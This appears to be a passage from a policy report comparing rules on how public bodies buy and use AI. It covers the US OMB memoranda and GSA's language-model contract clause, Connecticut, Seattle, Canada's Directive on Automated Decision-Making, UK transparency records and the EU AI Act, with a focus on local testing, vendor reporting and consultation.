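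### What federal agencies must do before using AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued two memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it.

In M-25-21, OMB reserves the strictest duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including police risk assessments of individuals, predictions used in bail and parole, diagnosis of patients, and detection of benefit fraud. An official who thinks one of these uses is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

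For a high-impact use, the agency's work runs roughly as follows:

1. It tests the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world.
2. It writes an impact assessment, which compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process and explains whether the data suit the purpose.
3. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
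4. It trains the staff who will use the output and arranges for human oversight.
5. It watches for harm, and for changes in the software or the data, for as long as the system is in use.

Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. If a use still falls short, the agency must safely stop it.

If a vendor keeps its code or data secret, the agency must still test the system another way, such as by sending it sample cases and recording the answers. If Illinois's child-welfare department had been a federal agency under these rules, it would have had to test Rapid Safety Feedback's model before sending the alerts to caseworkers, unless it had obtained a waiver or run the project as a pilot.

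Both exceptions are fairly wide. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement after deciding in writing that it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to renew the waiver each year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the same officer certifies them, although the agency should still follow the practices where it can. The pilot exemption is reasonable for a silent trial, in which nobody acts on the scores, but riskier for a pilot used to decide real cases.

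The duty to consult is weak. Agencies must give users and the public a way to submit feedback "where appropriate", and OMB suggests usability tests, hearings or comment forms. An agency's AI governance board is supposed to consult outside experts "as needed and appropriate", partly for their knowledge of the sector. A benefits office could plausibly comply by putting a comment form on its website, without asking a caseworker whether the model predicts the right outcome. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint* recommended more than this but was not binding.

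OMB's definition of AI also has a gap. It covers even very simple statistical models, so a hotline score built from a short formula would qualify in a federal agency. But it excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Federal versions of Michigan's MiDAS or Australia's Robodebt could therefore fall outside M-25-21, even though its list of high-impact uses includes detecting benefit fraud.

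### What federal agencies must do when buying AI

The buying rules apply to contracts that agencies advertised from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) has agencies start by convening a team of their own officials. It lists the expertise the team will probably need, including purchasing, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, law, data and programme evaluation, and "other areas as necessary". A social worker or a judge could join under that last item, but agencies don't have to include one.

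The team then identifies the risks, including whether the use is likely to be high-impact. Before choosing a product, the agency must test those on offer "to the greatest extent practicable". This is clearly better than the situation of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, which had to sign a contract before they could properly try a product.

The contract must also let the agency keep testing afterwards, perhaps every three or six months. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use data that it has defined itself, that the vendor cannot see, and that are "as similar as possible" to the data the system will process in use. Hiding the data prevents the vendor from tuning the model to the test cases. The vendor must allow enough access and time for the evaluation.

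OMB's rule comes closer to requiring local validation than any other federal rule described here, but it doesn't require it. OMB sets no minimum number of cases and no acceptable error rate. A national agency could test on records pooled from all its regional offices without examining any office separately. The agency may let the vendor do the testing, provided the agency watches closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to check, "if practicable".

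OMB's memorandum is less strict on other points that caused trouble for earlier buyers. Agencies must include contract terms against lock-in, but they only have to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Contracts can't stop an agency from sharing a vendor's test results internally, but the memorandum doesn't similarly protect sharing them with the public, so a parent or a defendant might never see them.

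The buying rules do not apply to AI inside a "common commercial product" such as a word processor. To qualify, the product must be widely available to the public and have substantial uses apart from AI. Specialised case-management software would probably not qualify, so the rules would cover a hidden component that ranked welfare claims, but an agency could apply them only if it knew the component was there.

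### A clause for language models

Both memoranda bind agencies and reach vendors only through contracts. GSA has now written its own contract terms in clause 552.239-7001, which it first published as a draft in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to add the clause to every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities".

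The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, quickly objected, warning that needless burdens could push firms out of the market and leave agencies with less access to new technology. On 17 June, GSA published a second draft that narrowed the clause to large language models that handle government data. According to Crowell &amp; Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the agency also protected trade secrets, limited what a contractor might owe for shutting a system down, and promised written notice and a chance to fix faults before it ended a contract for cause.

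The second draft drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, urged GSA to withdraw the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The company thought it was irrational to hold platform providers responsible for models they did not control. Nvidia worried instead that the duties would fall on developers who publish a model for anyone to download and never see any government data.

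Both companies have a point, since a platform company can't stop a developer from changing or withdrawing a model. But if neither company is responsible, the agency has to answer for software it understands less well than either of them. Michigan's fraud cases showed that it can take a long time to settle in court who is responsible.

GSA issued the final text in late September. Contracting officers could use it at once and had to use it from 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the main concession is that the clause no longer covers AI that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. GSA also extended the duties only to those subcontractors who handle government data, and capped a contractor's liability for the cost of decommissioning a system at 25% of the affected order.

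The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. The agency's final clause goes further and lets the government suspend use at any time, which gives federal buyers the kind of refusal power that reviewers in some cities lacked.

The clause is a class deviation, like the rewritten parts of the main federal rulebook, so GSA's contracting officers must follow it even though it isn't yet in the agency's permanent regulations. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment but has not announced dates. Contracting officers decide whether to add new terms to contracts GSA has already signed (GSA, 2026).

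### What vendors must report

Under the final clause, a contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes a model's output materially more biased, weakens the model's safety limits, or makes it less accurate or truthful. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm the contractor found.

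If a vendor updates a model on 1 March and discovers on 20 May that the new version misses more urgent cases, it has until 27 May to report this. By then, the agency will have used the worse version for 87 days. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a vendor that never looks for such a drop never faces a deadline. The rule therefore works best for faults that show up in a vendor's general tests and worst for those that appear only in one office's records.

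The clause does give buyers time to test a planned replacement. Before a contractor withdraws or replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. An office that used a language model to screen 100 calls a week would see about 430 new calls in 30 days, and would not yet know how any of them turned out. To compare the versions well in that time, it would already need a set of closed cases with known outcomes to run through both.

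The window can also shrink when the contractor has built its product on another company's model, because the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice. It must also make best efforts to offer the replacement as soon as it can. In a recent example from Zava, the AI company Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire one of its models on 30 November. If a contractor had taken the full five business days, or one week, to pass on that notice, the agency would have had 54 days left.

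GSA also reserves the right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", among other things. Zava adds that the government can test the system as its own staff use it, and that contractors must make best efforts to supply the tools for this. Testing the system in use is much more informative than testing a separate demonstration version.

The phrase about ideology bothers some civil liberties groups. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but worries that officials could call content ideological simply because they dislike it (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The wording comes from a 2025 executive order against "woke AI", which requires agencies to buy only models that follow its "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most of the language about those principles from the final clause. Jessica Tillipman,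 a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was.

GSA's AI contract clause overrides a contractor's standard terms of service where the two conflict, including terms that staff accept by clicking a button, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This provision is less prominent, but it may help buyers a good deal, because several of the problems that city employees described began with a vendor's standard terms.

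At the end of the contract, the vendor must also permanently delete the government's data, including copies and backups, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects people's privacy, but the agency should export its records of past outputs first, or it could lose them.

None of these accounts of the final clause describes a duty to validate a model locally or to consult professional, regional or site-specific experts. The government has the right to test a model but does not have to. The clause also does not cover most of the software discussed so far. Epic's sepsis model, COMPAS and the hotline score are not language models, so a federal agency that bought similar products would have only the memoranda to rely on.

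### Connecticut and Seattle

A few American states and cities have gone further for their own purchases. Connecticut passed a law in 2023 that requires state agencies to assess whether an AI system will cause unlawful discrimination before they start using it. The state publishes an inventory that lists each system's vendor and whether the agency did an assessment beforehand, and a central department keeps reassessing systems in use. The requirement is binding but covers only discrimination, so a model that is equally inaccurate for every group could still pass.

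Seattle's surveillance ordinance, adopted in 2017, gives the public more of a say. A city department that wants a new surveillance technology has to write an impact report and hold a public meeting, and a community working group comments on the report. The elected city council then votes on whether to allow the technology. Residents have no direct veto, but their representatives can reject the technology, whereas Amsterdam's Participation Council couldn't veto Smart Check. The ordinance covers tools for watching people, so it wouldn't apply to a risk score calculated from existing records.

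### Canada's impact assessment and peer review

Canada has the clearest requirement to consult an expert. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. The directive applies whether the department built the system or bought it.

A department first answers a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about the system's purpose, data and likely effects. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels, from little impact that is easy to reverse (level I) to very high impact that may be permanent (level IV). Higher levels bring stricter duties. At levels III and IV, for instance, a person must make the final decision.

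From level II upwards, the department must arrange a peer review, typically by at least one qualified expert, and publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. At level IV, the review needs at least two experts. They can come from a university, another government body, a non-profit organisation or a specialist company.

The directive requires an outside review but not local knowledge, so the reviewer could be a professor of statistics who has never seen the office where the system will run. That reviewer might well catch a badly chosen test but would be less likely to know that staff leave a certain field blank. The directive would still have helped in the *Ewert* case, had it existed then and covered those tools, because a competent reviewer should have asked whether anyone had tested them on Indigenous prisoners.

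Departments must also test their data and models for unintended bias before launch and monitor results on a schedule. When they license proprietary software, they have to keep the right to access and test it for audits, investigations and court cases. New Hampshire either had no such arrangement for its child-welfare model or did not use it. Canada enforces the directive internally, through the Treasury Board, which sets management rules for federal departments. No independent regulator can fine a department for breaking it.

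### The United Kingdom's guidance and records

The British government relies mostly on advice. Its 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement* recommend a team with varied expertise, an early look at the quality of the data, and an assessment of the system's likely effects. A buyer who follows them would do much of what local experts need, but no rule requires buyers to follow them.

The binding rule, in force since 2024, requires UK central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The record explains what the tool does, who supplied it, what data it uses and how staff oversee it. Local councils and police forces are encouraged, but not required, to publish records. Since councils run child protection in England, a council there could use a version of the hotline score without publishing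 a record.

A record helps outsiders ask questions about a system, but a department can publish an accurate record without ever having tested the system on its own cases.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU puts more of the duty on vendors than the other governments discussed here. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies some uses as high-risk, including deciding who gets public benefits, assessing individuals for the police and assisting judges. The company that develops such a system (the "provider") must test it, document it and tell buyers how accurate it is. Where appropriate, the system's instructions must also include its performance for particular groups of people, a figure that vendors refused to give some American cities.

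One requirement directly relevant to local fit is that the provider's data must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where people will use the system. In practice, the provider defines that setting when it describes the product's intended purpose. A company that describes its market as "municipal welfare services" might have to show less about any one town than one that names the town.

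The buyer (the "deployer") must also follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep the logs for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. Before first using most high-risk systems, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must name the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of those groups and independent experts, but the binding articles don't require it. In similar cases, a public body may rely on an existing assessment by someone else, so one city could reuse another's even if their populations differed.

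A buyer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A city that retrained a bought model on its own records might therefore have to document and test the model as a manufacturer would. The city could avoid these duties by leaving the model unchanged, even when retraining would make it more accurate for local people.

As adopted, the Act applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses like these until technical standards were ready, or until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A buyer should check the current text of the Act before assuming that a vendor already owes it these documents. Companies that break the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides whether its own public bodies can be fined.

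### Who has to make the system fit?

Rules that bind only the agency can fail if the vendor won't cooperate, so a Canadian department or a US federal agency has to obtain the information it needs through the contract. Binding only the vendor can also fail, because no vendor knows every customer's forms, staff and routines. The EU's rules bind both the agency and the vendor, as do GSA's clause and the OMB memoranda together for US federal purchases of language models.

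All of these rules leave the decisions that depend most on local conditions to the buyer. None sets the share of true cases a system must catch, the number of local cases a test must include, or the false-alert rate at which an agency must stop using the system. A legislature can't sensibly set those numbers for every office, but it could require each agency to set its own limits before a trial and publish them, much as Canada requires departments to publish peer reviews. An agency that accepted a product that missed those limits would then have to explain why.

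The rules are weakest on consultation. Canada requires an outside expert for all but the lowest-risk systems, and Seattle requires a public meeting for one class of technology. Under the other rules in the table, an agency can buy a decision system without consulting anyone whose work it will affect.

### Do public bodies comply?

Compliance started slowly in Britain, the best-documented case. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 transparency records by January 2025, almost a year after publication became mandatory. Departments have published more since, and a missing record doesn't prove that a tool is faulty. But writing a record is far easier than running a local trial, so the slow start suggests that a mandate without a penalty may not achieve much.

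According to the Brookings count, more than half the entries in the 2025 US federal inventories omit how the system was developed. Some gaps may be legitimate, since agencies don't have to answer every question about every use. Readers also can't tell from an inventory whether an agency's pre-deployment test was any good. Waivers are easier to follow because agencies must publish a summary of each one or state that they have none.

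GSA's clause has been mandatory for less than seven weeks, so it is too early to judge. The first useful evidence will be whether agencies run their own tests and whether vendors report harmful changes before their customers find them.
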